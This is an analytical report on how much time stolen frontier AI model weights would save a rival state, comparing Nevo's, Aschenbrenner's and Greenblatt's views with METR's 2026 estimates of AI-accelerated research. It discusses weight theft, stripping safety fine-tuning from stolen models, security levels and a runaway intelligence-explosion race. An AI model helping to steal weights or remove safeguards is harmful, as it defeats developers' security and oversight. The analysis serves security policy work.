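# How Much Time Stolen AI Model Weights Would Save a Rival State: Analysts' Estimates

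## What "time saved by theft" means and how it is calculated

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Estimates of how much time a rival state would save by stealing a leading model's weights range from years to almost nothing. Sella Nevo of RAND, an American policy research organisation, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that theft might bring "years of advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that the theft of a model able to do AI research would erase the entire American lead. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, theft cuts the American lead over China by a few months. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that the weights are worth much if models that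 anyone can download trail the best ones by only a couple of months.

These estimates differ partly because analysts disagree about AI and about China, the rival in most of the discussion (Nevo spoke of attackers in general). They also differ because analysts are estimating different things.

### What a thief gets

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer chooses the structure, or architecture, and training then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers inside that structure, until the outputs are good. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, fill a file that RAND (2024) put in the terabytes. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

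Copying the file costs very little compared with producing it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cited an estimate that training GPT-4 took the equivalent of several thousand years of work by a single graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI models. The developer also needed training data, rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4, and methods for using data and compute (processing power) efficiently. Nevo pointed out that the direct training cost excludes staff and infrastructure. These figures describe models from 2023, and costs were already rising fast when Nevo gave them.

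Running a finished model is far cheaper than training one. RAND estimated the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Besides the compute to run the model, the thief needs to know its architecture, which RAND thought was easier to steal than the weights and might be possible to infer from them. A state needs much more than this to run the model at scale, but it still avoids most of the developer's spending.

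Once a state runs the weights on its own machines, the developer can no longer monitor how it uses the model. The state can remove the model's trained refusals with some further training and use it for whatever it likes, including AI research. But Banerjee argues that weights reveal the architecture and not much else about how the developer built the model. They don't contain the unpublished methods, or algorithmic secrets, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes as spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, with no single file containing them all.

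Time saved also captures only one kind of damage, the effect on competition between states. Nevo worried most about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, such as building a biological weapon, and in that case it hardly matters that the developer has a better model a few months later.

### The formula

Time saved is how much earlier the rival has a given capability because of the theft. Start the clock at month 0, when the leader has the model. Without the theft, the rival would match that model at month *g*. Instead it steals the weights at month *s* and then needs *a* months of adaptation time before the model runs usefully at scale. The rival therefore has the capability at month *s* + *a* when it would otherwise have waited until month *g*:

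time saved = *g* − *s* − *a*

remaining lag = *s* + *a*

The remaining lag is how far the rival still trails the leader once the stolen model works. At month *s* + *a*, the rival is running the model the leader had at month 0, and the leader has spent those months working on a newer one.

Suppose the theft happens at month 2 and adaptation takes one month. Three different rivals would then get very different things out of it.

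| Month when the rival would match the model without theft (*g*) | Month when the stolen model works (*s* + *a*) | Time saved | Remaining lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 27 months | 3 months |
| 8 | 3 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 3 | none | 3 months, with or without the theft |

If *g* is below 3, the formula gives a negative number. In that case the rival would ignore the stolen copy and use its own model, so the saving is zero.

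Each month a thief takes to get the model running reduces the time saved by one month. A three-month delay uses up a tenth of the possible saving when *g* is 30 and more than a third when *g* is 8. A rough estimate of adaptation time is therefore enough for someone who believes the rival is years away, but if the rival is thought to be only a few months away, adaptation time may determine whether the theft saves much time at all.

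Since neither *s* nor *a* can be negative, the saving can never exceed *g*. If a spy copied the file on the day training ended and the rival state had it running that afternoon, the theft would save the full *g* months. A claim that a theft saves two years in matching a model therefore implies that the rival would otherwise have needed at least two years.

So *g* is the number to argue about, and it is easy to get wrong. Estimating it means considering every route to the capability except theft. The rival might build an equivalent model, train one on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation), or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. A country with no serious AI developer may be decades from building a frontier model and still have a *g* of a few months, if someone else will publish the weights of a comparable model by then. This is why Banerjee's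 argument depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

The size of *s* depends partly on the developer's defences. RAND grades these from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) define SL5 the same way in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and describe the attackers at that level as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) counts a developer as reaching a given level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attackers from stealing them in under two months. If a developer's security is below the level needed to stop its attacker, *s* could easily be as short as the one in the table.

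### Forward-looking and backward-looking gaps

Analysts often publish estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, put the gap at three to six months. Such estimates usually shouldn't be used as *g*, because they measure something else.

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had what the follower has today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has today. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that "the gap" typically means the backward-looking one. That gap is easier to measure because both models already exist, so an analyst can test them and look up the dates. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the follower's compute and talent and about how much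 AI itself will speed up the work. The formula still needs the forward-looking gap, because the time saved by theft depends on when the rival would have matched the stolen model on its own.

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace. Otherwise they can differ widely. If the leader is ten points ahead on a test and gains two points a month, it was at the follower's present score five months ago, so the backward-looking gap is five months. If the follower gains one point a month, it will need ten months to reach the leader's present score, so the forward-looking gap is ten months. When both sides progress steadily, the forward-looking gap is the backward-looking gap multiplied by the leader's pace and divided by the follower's. If the follower improves faster than the leader, the forward-looking gap is shorter than the published backward-looking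 one.

Progress also comes in steps, because developers release models every few weeks or months. When the leader releases a much stronger model, which is the one a thief would want, the backward-looking gap may not change at all, because it depends on older models that the follower has come close to matching.

Both effects show up in scaling01's figures for July 2026, just after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi-K3. Using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the American company Anthropic had announced in April, did not affect that figure because Kimi-K3 was far below its level. scaling01 also estimated how long after the announcement of Mythos Preview a Chinese developer would match it, and got 8.6 months from Moonshot's trend, 8.8 from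 that of another Chinese developer, Z AI, and 11 from the trend for Chinese models as a whole.

With the same three-month delay as before, a *g* of 8.6 months gives a saving of 5.6 months. Wrongly using the backward-looking gap as *g* gives 1.4 to 2.3 months, less than half as much. The 8.6-month figure is the better one, but it is also less certain. For Z AI, scaling01's interval runs from 6.6 to 12.5 months, which would put the saving anywhere between 3.6 and 9.5 months.

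The estimate also depends on the starting date. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April, although scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the identical version. If month 0 is the first day of internal use, *g* grows by six weeks. The possible saving grows too, because a thief already inside the company's network could steal the model before the public knows it exists.

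### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

So far, "time saved" has meant how much sooner the rival matches the stolen model. A reader worried about a race between states may care more about how much sooner the rival reaches the next model, or how far behind it remains. These are separate quantities, and analysts do not always specify which one their published figures refer to.

Nevo compared the attacker's position with where it "would have been otherwise", so Nevo's "years" are time saved. In AI 2027, China is about six months behind before the theft, and its remaining lag some months afterwards is about two months. Aschenbrenner contrasts a lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months. Both numbers describe how far ahead the United States would still be, not how much time a thief would gain. For the theft in the first row of the table above, one writer could correctly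 report "27 months" and another "three months".

The benefit of matching a model sooner is also temporary. A rival with a *g* of 8 that gets the stolen model working at month 3 has, until month 8, a capability it would otherwise have lacked. Those five months may matter a great deal in a crisis or a cyber campaign. But if the stolen model did nothing for the rival's own research in the meantime, then from month 8 onwards the rival is where it would have been without the theft, and its next model arrives no sooner. Its lag behind the leader grows from three months when the stolen model started working to eight by month 8, because the leader keeps advancing while the rival has nothing newer.

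The calculation changes if the stolen model speeds up the rival's research. The usual measure of this is a research multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest in AI 2027 that China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% by stealing Agent-1, a fictional American model from early 2026. Suppose a rival steals a model at month 3 that it would have matched on its own at month 8, and that either model would give a multiplier of 1.5. In those five months, the rival does work that would have taken 7.5 months at its old pace, which puts it 2.5 months of work ahead. It would have reached the faster pace at month 8 anyway, and at that pace the extra work takes about 1.7 months, so the rival reaches its next model only about 1.7 months sooner, even though the theft saved it five months in matching the stolen one.

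For a constant multiplier *m*, the saving on the next model is (*g* − *s* − *a*) × (1 − 1/*m*). Banerjee's main exception to the view that stolen weights are worth little is an unreleased model that makes research five times faster. In the example, such a model would save four months on its successor, and as *m* rises the saving approaches five months. The formula probably overstates the saving when *m* is low, because it treats all progress as research. The multiplier in AI 2027 applies only to better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from more compute, which stolen weights don't provide.

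The calculation also holds the multiplier fixed, which may understate the effect of a very capable model. If the stolen model helps build a better one that speeds up research further, the head start can compound and need not end at month *g*. Aschenbrenner most fears this case, in which a rival that was far behind steals an automated AI researcher and starts its own runaway improvement. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) makes much the same argument. Even such a rival begins *s* + *a* months behind, so it can close the whole lead only if the theft and adaptation take almost no time or if it afterwards moves faster than the leader.

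## The claim that stolen weights would save years

Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on weight security, made his remark about "years" in the August 2024 podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. Luisa Rodriguez had asked him whether stolen weights lose much of their value because the next generation of models will soon surpass them. Nevo said it depended on what the attacker wanted. He accepted that the point was relevant to competition between countries over who has the most capable models, but said theft still "might give an attacker years of advantage". He added that he worried most about someone misusing a stolen model.

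Nevo made this remark offhand and hedged it with "might". He gave no calculation and named no rival. Earlier in the interview he had listed terrorist organisations, rogue states and anarchist hacker groups among those who would use AI for harm, so his "attacker" may be much further from building a frontier model than China is.

Still, it is a good answer to Rodriguez's question. When the leader releases a newer model, the thief falls further behind but keeps the old one. In the earlier example of a rival 30 months from matching the stolen model, the theft saves 27 months however many better models the leader builds in the meantime.

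### The argument from cost

Nevo reasoned that weights cost much more to produce than to run. A thief avoids the cost of producing them, and Nevo called what it would still need, including some machine learning skill, "fairly small potatoes" by comparison. RAND noted that an attacker who fails to copy the weights can reproduce them only by assembling all of the developer's inputs.

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A state that stole the model could spend that sum on running it instead. At RAND's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, the money would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or roughly 12 trillion words.

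The claim that stolen weights would save years is strongest for a state with no AI industry. To build its own frontier model, such a state would have to buy chips, which may be subject to export controls, find power and buildings for them, collect data and recruit people who have trained large models before. It can do some of this in parallel, but its engineers can't practise large training runs until the chips are in place, and their first attempts may well fail. Stolen weights let the state skip all of these steps. The state may also be able to steal each new generation of models, which could keep it a few months behind the leader indefinitely, while its own programme would have trailed by years.

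RAND's reports support the argument that stealing weights would save money, but they don't show that it would save years. When RAND published an interim version in 2023, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quoted its explanation that weights matter so much because they result from many costly inputs. Someone who acquired them could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The final report of 2024 makes the same case and adds dollar figures. Neither explanation says how much time theft would save. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an interview from June 2024, Nevo and his co-author Dan Lahav said that theft removes "a huge barrier" to recreating a model, but not how long an attacker would otherwise need to overcome it. The five years that SecurityWeek mentions is how long developers might need to put the necessary defences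 in place. "Years of advantage" therefore seems to be Nevo's own judgement and not a finding of RAND's research.

Other specialists who argue from cost give a shorter time or none. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a thief gets a model's capabilities without the world-class team, the "months of research time" and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5 security, described weight theft in *Security* (2025) as giving away very expensive intellectual property for free, but thought it much more damaging that a thief can then remove safety precautions such as safety fine-tuning. She did not estimate the time a thief would save.

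Toner's "months" and Nevo's "years" are compatible because they measure different things. Toner counted the time the developer spent on the model, whereas Nevo compared the attacker with where it would have been without the theft. A developer might need six months to train a model that another country could not match for five years. The developer's time is a reasonable guide to *g*, the month in which the rival would match the model without theft, only if the rival has similar chips, staff and know-how and starts work when the developer finishes.

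### Why money saved is not time saved

Training cost is also a poor guide to *g*, because the same spending can buy a model in months or in years. Suppose that training a model takes 5,000 GPU-years, or 5,000 years of work by one graphics processor. A developer with 20,000 processors can finish in three months, and a developer with 1,000 needs five years. (In practice the work does not divide up this neatly.) If both rent their processors at the same hourly rate, they pay the same amount. Stealing the model would therefore save either developer the same sum, but it would save the second almost five years more than the first.

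The cost of training also doesn't separate the states that could build a frontier model from those that couldn't. Chan testified to a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. At that rate, it would spend $200 million, the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, about every four days. North Korea could have found the money too. RAND cited an estimate that the regime spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so one year of that spending would have covered GPT-4's reported training cost at least five times over. North Korea lacks the chips and the experienced people, and it can't quickly buy either.

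A follower also pays less than the leader did. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights cites research showing that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend held and the follower had access to the better methods, it could have trained an equivalent of GPT-4 two years later with about an eighth of the original compute, or for around $10 million at the same prices. The leader's training cost therefore overstates what a thief saves, and the gap grows the longer the rival would otherwise have taken.

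Saving money sometimes does save time. Chan describes Chinese developers, particularly start-ups, as short of compute because of American export controls and limited capital. If such a developer steals a model equivalent to one it was about to train, it can cancel the training run and use the chips for its next model. This saves roughly the length of the cancelled run, which is likely to be months. If the developer does the run anyway, perhaps to gain experience, it saves neither the money nor the time on the chips.

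### Which states would otherwise be years behind

Stolen weights would save the rival years only if it would otherwise have matched the model at least 27 months after the leader first had it. This takes "years" to mean at least two and assumes, as before, that the thief has the model running three months after the leader first had it.

China is far from meeting this condition in 2026. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at CSET that studies AI and cybersecurity, told a congressional commission in April that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Chan's figure was "several months or more". Both seem to be backward-looking gaps, so the forward-looking gap could be longer. But a backward-looking gap of six months corresponds to a forward-looking one of 27 months only if American models improve four and a half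 times as fast as Chinese ones. For Mythos Preview, scaling01's forward-looking estimates ran from 8.6 to 11 months. On those estimates, China would have saved less than a year even if it had stolen the model on the day of its announcement and run it at once.

The claim looks doubtful for China even at the time Nevo made it. By January 2025, less than six months after the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released two models, V3 and R1, that RAND describes as competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks. This suggests that stealing the best American model in August 2024 would have saved China at most six months in reaching that level on those tests. That is an inference from release dates, not an estimate by RAND. A model can also do well on benchmarks and be worse at other work, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between six months and two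 years.

Lohn also suggests that the best American weights may have been worth less to China than their cost implies. American companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever the expense. Chinese developers, in Lohn's view, have been trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for most purposes, and a country with that aim gains little from having the best model some months early. Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently but are now growing, partly because the leading models give an advantage in cyber operations. Anthropic also did not offer Mythos for general use, so China would have to steal it to find out what it can do. Both are good reasons to steal a model even if the theft would not save years.

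States with no frontier programme fit Nevo's claim much better. Thiergart pointed out that even if China has caught up, other countries with strong cyber forces may still want to attack American developers. Russia is an obvious candidate. Investigators attribute the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. Nevo said in the interview that the group put backdoors in the systems of 18,000 organisations, targeted more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went undetected for about 14 months. A state that skilled at espionage, with no frontier developer of its own, would seem to have the most to gain from theft. North Korea is probably in a similar position, although it might struggle to find enough chips to run a stolen model at scale, which would lengthen the adaptation time.

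Even for these states, theft saves years only if they would otherwise build the model themselves. They could instead wait for someone else to publish one. Lohn notes that Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models and offer them free. If a Chinese developer matches a frontier model after nine months and publishes the weights immediately, then *g* is nine months for Russia and North Korea too, and theft saves them no more than it saves China. The weights of Llama, a Meta model that Nevo considered frontier or close to it, leaked in March 2023. In July, Meta released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for wide use, so someone with the leaked copy was about four months ahead of someone who waited. Llama is a favorable case for waiting, though, because Meta had been sharing the weights with almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway.

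The claim is therefore most plausible for a model that will have no published equivalent for years. Developers might hold back the weights of models good at designing biological weapons or breaking into networks, for example, or China might decide to keep its best models to itself. A state that can't build such a model would have no substitute for the stolen copy. This also fits Nevo's greater worry about misuse, since the models developers are most reluctant to publish would probably be the ones he least wants an attacker to have.

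### Later statements by Nevo and RAND

Nevo again made the case for protecting weights in early 2025, in a talk with Lahav shortly after DeepSeek's models attracted worldwide attention. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo gave three reasons for securing frontier AI: its commercial value, its importance to national security and the potential for catastrophic harm. They did not mention a rival gaining years of advantage.

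RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), a July interview with Nevo, does not include the remark either. Nevo said his greatest concern for the next year was cyberattacks, particularly the spread of models that can carry out an entire operation for someone with no skill. He also discussed RAND's recommendations for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, so he still takes the theft of AI systems very seriously. Since neither the talk nor the interview included a question about how much time a thief would save, his silence should not be read as a retraction.

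The closest thing to a repetition of the claim is about the theft of algorithmic insights. RAND warned in a report on such insights, which Nevo co-wrote and which came out three days before that interview, that stealing them "could compress years of AI progress for adversaries". It said stolen weights would provide "immediate, deployable capability" but didn't say how much time they would save.

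## The claim that theft matters little until models can do AI research, and then erases the whole lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the value of stolen weights depends on whether the model can do AI research. In *Lock Down the Labs*, from June 2024, he wrote that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe "doesn't do that much" for China. He expected this to change within a few years, once a model could do the work of the people who build AI. If China stole that model, "any lead the US had would vanish". Nevo's remark about years of advantage came two months later. Both men wanted much stronger security, but they gave nearly opposite answers about the models of the time, perhaps because Aschenbrenner was considering only China.

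### Aschenbrenner's argument

A thief with GPT-4's weights could run GPT-4 but would need algorithmic secrets to build its successor. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought these secrets were more urgent to protect than the weights, and that they would help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

An automated AI researcher would remove this limit. Aschenbrenner doesn't spell out why, but he seems to assume that such a model could rediscover methods its weights don't contain. The thief could run many copies of it, so a shortage of good researchers, which normally holds back a distant rival, would no longer matter. The copies could design a better model, which could then help design the next one. Aschenbrenner calls this process an intelligence explosion and thinks China could start its own "even if they had previously been way behind".

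Aschenbrenner worried most about safety. With a comfortable lead, the United States could spend an extra six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Political leaders would also have time to decide what to do about new weapons. With China close behind, both countries would find it hard to slow down.

Some people had told Aschenbrenner that the United States would stay just ahead after a leak because it was faster in other ways. He replied that China might build more power stations and data centres and take fewer precautions, so having equally good models could be enough for it to win. He added that even if the United States did stay ahead, a lead of one to two months would be far more dangerous than a lead of one to two years.

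Those figures are remaining leads, not months saved, and Aschenbrenner showed no calculation behind them. If the longer lead is how far behind China would be without any leak, and the shorter one is how far behind it would be afterwards, his figures imply that the leak would save China 10 to 23 months. He was also discussing leaks of algorithmic secrets and weights together, so it is unclear how much of the difference he would attribute to the weights alone.

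The claim that theft would leave a lead of one to two months is easier to defend than the claim that it would leave none, because theft and adaptation take time. Even a short lead could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. If research ran at ten times its present speed, the leader would make 20 months of progress, at today's pace, in two months. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that a lead of even months on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could be militarily decisive. So after a theft the United States might still have much better models than China but no time for a six-month pause.

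He concluded that developers had to start on security in 2024, even though the weights of the time mattered little, because defences against a determined state take years to build. He added that the weights may be hardest to protect when they are most valuable. To automate its research, a company would run a huge number of copies of the model, probably on the large clusters that serve its customers. A thief could then take the weights from those clusters as well as from the training cluster.

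### Which models a rival would steal

The outcome Aschenbrenner fears requires the rival to get a particular model at about the right time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered how likely this was in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025), written soon after DeepSeek's releases had persuaded many people that China was catching up. The releases changed Greenblatt's view less because he already expected that, if transformative AI came soon, China would steal the American models that mattered.

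He divided future models into three groups:

| Model | Security Greenblatt expected | Whether a rival steals it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the labour in AI research tenfold | Perhaps SL3 or lower | Easily, if it wants to; it may not yet treat AI as a top priority |
| Outperforms top human experts | Perhaps SL4 or lower | Probably |
| Far beyond human ability | Better still, partly through AI's own work on security | Probably not, even with an unprecedented effort |

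In this forecast, the rival gets a model that can fully replace human experts, more or less the one Aschenbrenner feared losing. Greenblatt expected the two countries to be roughly equal except in compute, adaptation time and how well they use the models, so he did not conclude that the lead would vanish. He thought compute mattered most, because the stolen AI could help with the other two.

Greenblatt gave no number of months, and his forecast rests on guesses about security and motives that he labelled a rough picture. In it, a theft can make the models equal on the day the stolen copy starts working without making the countries equal from then on. Aschenbrenner's wording does not make this distinction. Greenblatt also thought DeepSeek's success meant that China would need less time to adapt a stolen model. A stronger Chinese industry would therefore cut both *g*, the month in which China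 would match the model unaided, and *a*, the adaptation time. Cutting *g* reduces the time saved, while cutting *a* increases it.

Covino and Delaney also wrote in the months after DeepSeek's breakthrough. In The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, they argue that public attention is on the wrong models, and that the most valuable ones to steal are those that developers are still testing or use only internally, including specialised models for AI research. They think such a theft could help Chinese developers build the next generation of models and bring China long-term parity with the United States.

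They do not estimate how long this would take. The 7 to 10 months they mention is other experts' estimate of how far Chinese AI lagged at the time. Their focus on internal models still fits the formula. A rival can test a released model, pay to use it and train its own model on the outputs, all of which should lower *g*. It can't do any of this with a model that no outsider can access, so stealing one should save more time.

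Evidence from 2026 supports this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. A rival that judged the American frontier by released models would underestimate both how far behind it was and how much it could steal.

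### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

In 2024 nobody could say how close Aschenbrenner's condition was to being met. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the most detailed outside attempt since then to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

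METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

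If progress doubles, AI may not be the only cause. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

METR's finding about autonomy bears most directly on Aschenbrenner's argument. Anthropic has a very good AI research assistant but not yet an automated researcher. Bot Mutiny reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

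Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which implies that a rival who stole its research data would learn something useful even without the weights.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are another possible explanation for the public evidence. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not good enough at the time to have caused this. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning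 training later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI likewise found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, and that one of its four measures, built from a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration.

This is a serious objection to relying on the index. METR accepts part of it, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. But METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement while that evidence is redacted.

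Data on programming point the same way as METR's estimate but are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) argues from this figure that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The reasoning is roughly that if researchers spent half the day on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers are using code in place of some of the other work. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The extra code may also be worth less, and one commenter on Kwa's post described testing more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

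*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Alan Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much AI R&D work AI does in practice, and proposes tracking other things, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. A state deciding whether a theft was worthwhile would want to know the same things, and it too would have to guess at most of them from outside.

#### Anthropic's threshold

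Anthropic's own assessments have changed quickly. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate just below two, and the company thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private version that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

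Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November the company announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The day before the filing, it had stated that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

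The distinction matters because a thief gets a current model, not an expected one. Anthropic's announcement is therefore good evidence that its next models will be more valuable to steal, but weaker evidence about the value of its present ones. Mowshowitz reports, however, that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

#### OpenAI's training data

Figures that OpenAI published in November seem to show a much larger acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports measurements of pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about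 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

The figure is the rate at which one measure is falling, and it does not separate AI's contribution from anything else, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a research multiplier of seven. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, and it had plenty of unused compute to scale up with. If so, the rapid fall is partly catching up and may not last.

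Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The sudden change in OpenAI's loss data does not appear in two broader measures of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

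Anthropic's data are therefore the better guide to a multiplier, despite the redactions. The rise to about twice the old pace surprised some specialists. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### What a theft would save today

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much sooner a theft would give the rival its *next* model. No source gives one, so the estimates below are this report's own inferences.

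If progress at Anthropic has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies progress by about 1.7. In the earlier example based on scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, theft gives a Chinese developer the model after three months instead of 8.6. Under the formula for a constant multiplier, the developer's next model would then arrive about 2.3 months sooner.

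Even that is probably too high for China. The formula measures the speedup over whatever the rival was using before, and Chinese developers already have capable models. If those models speed up their research 1.3 times, the stolen model would speed it up only about another 1.3 times, and the saving on the next model would fall to about 1.3 months. The result also depends on METR's uncertain estimate of the acceleration. If progress at Anthropic had tripled, AI had caused the whole increase and the rival's own models had contributed nothing, the saving would be 3.7 months.

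These gains are useful, but they don't erase a lead. The rival also needs many good researchers for the model to assist. A country with no serious AI programme would gain much less, because it would have little research to speed up by 1.7 times. Aschenbrenner's claim that even a distant rival could catch up depends on a model that can replace researchers, and METR's finding on autonomy suggests that Anthropic had no such model in October 2026.

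Faster American research could also make theft more valuable by lengthening *g*. If China is five months behind on the backward-looking measure and the leader goes from matching China's pace to doubling it, *g* rises from five months to ten. With a three-month delay, theft then saves seven months instead of two in matching the stolen model, even if the rival never uses the model for research. This holds only if Chinese developers don't also speed up, and they seem likely to do so somewhat because they have AI to help them too.

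The present estimates may not stay valid for long. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This projection extends a recent trend and could easily be wrong in either direction. But if it is about right, Anthropic could have the kind of model that Aschenbrenner described in about a year. A spy who got into a developer's network in December 2026 might then do better to stay hidden and wait for that model than to risk discovery by copying the current one.

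Aschenbrenner's argument suggests that the value of theft jumps once models can do research, whereas the formula suggests a gradual rise. With *g* and the delay unchanged, multipliers of 1.5, 3 and 10 save about 1.9, 3.7 and 5 months on the next model. A theft can bring the next model forward by more than 5.6 months only if the gains compound, which for a thief depends heavily on how many chips it has.

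### Whether compute would hold back the stolen researchers

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute. A rival with a million excellent automated researchers might have far too few chips to run the experiments they proposed. If running experiments takes half the time on a typical project, researchers who did everything else instantly would only double the pace. On this view, chips would still limit the rival after it stole a model, much as they did before.

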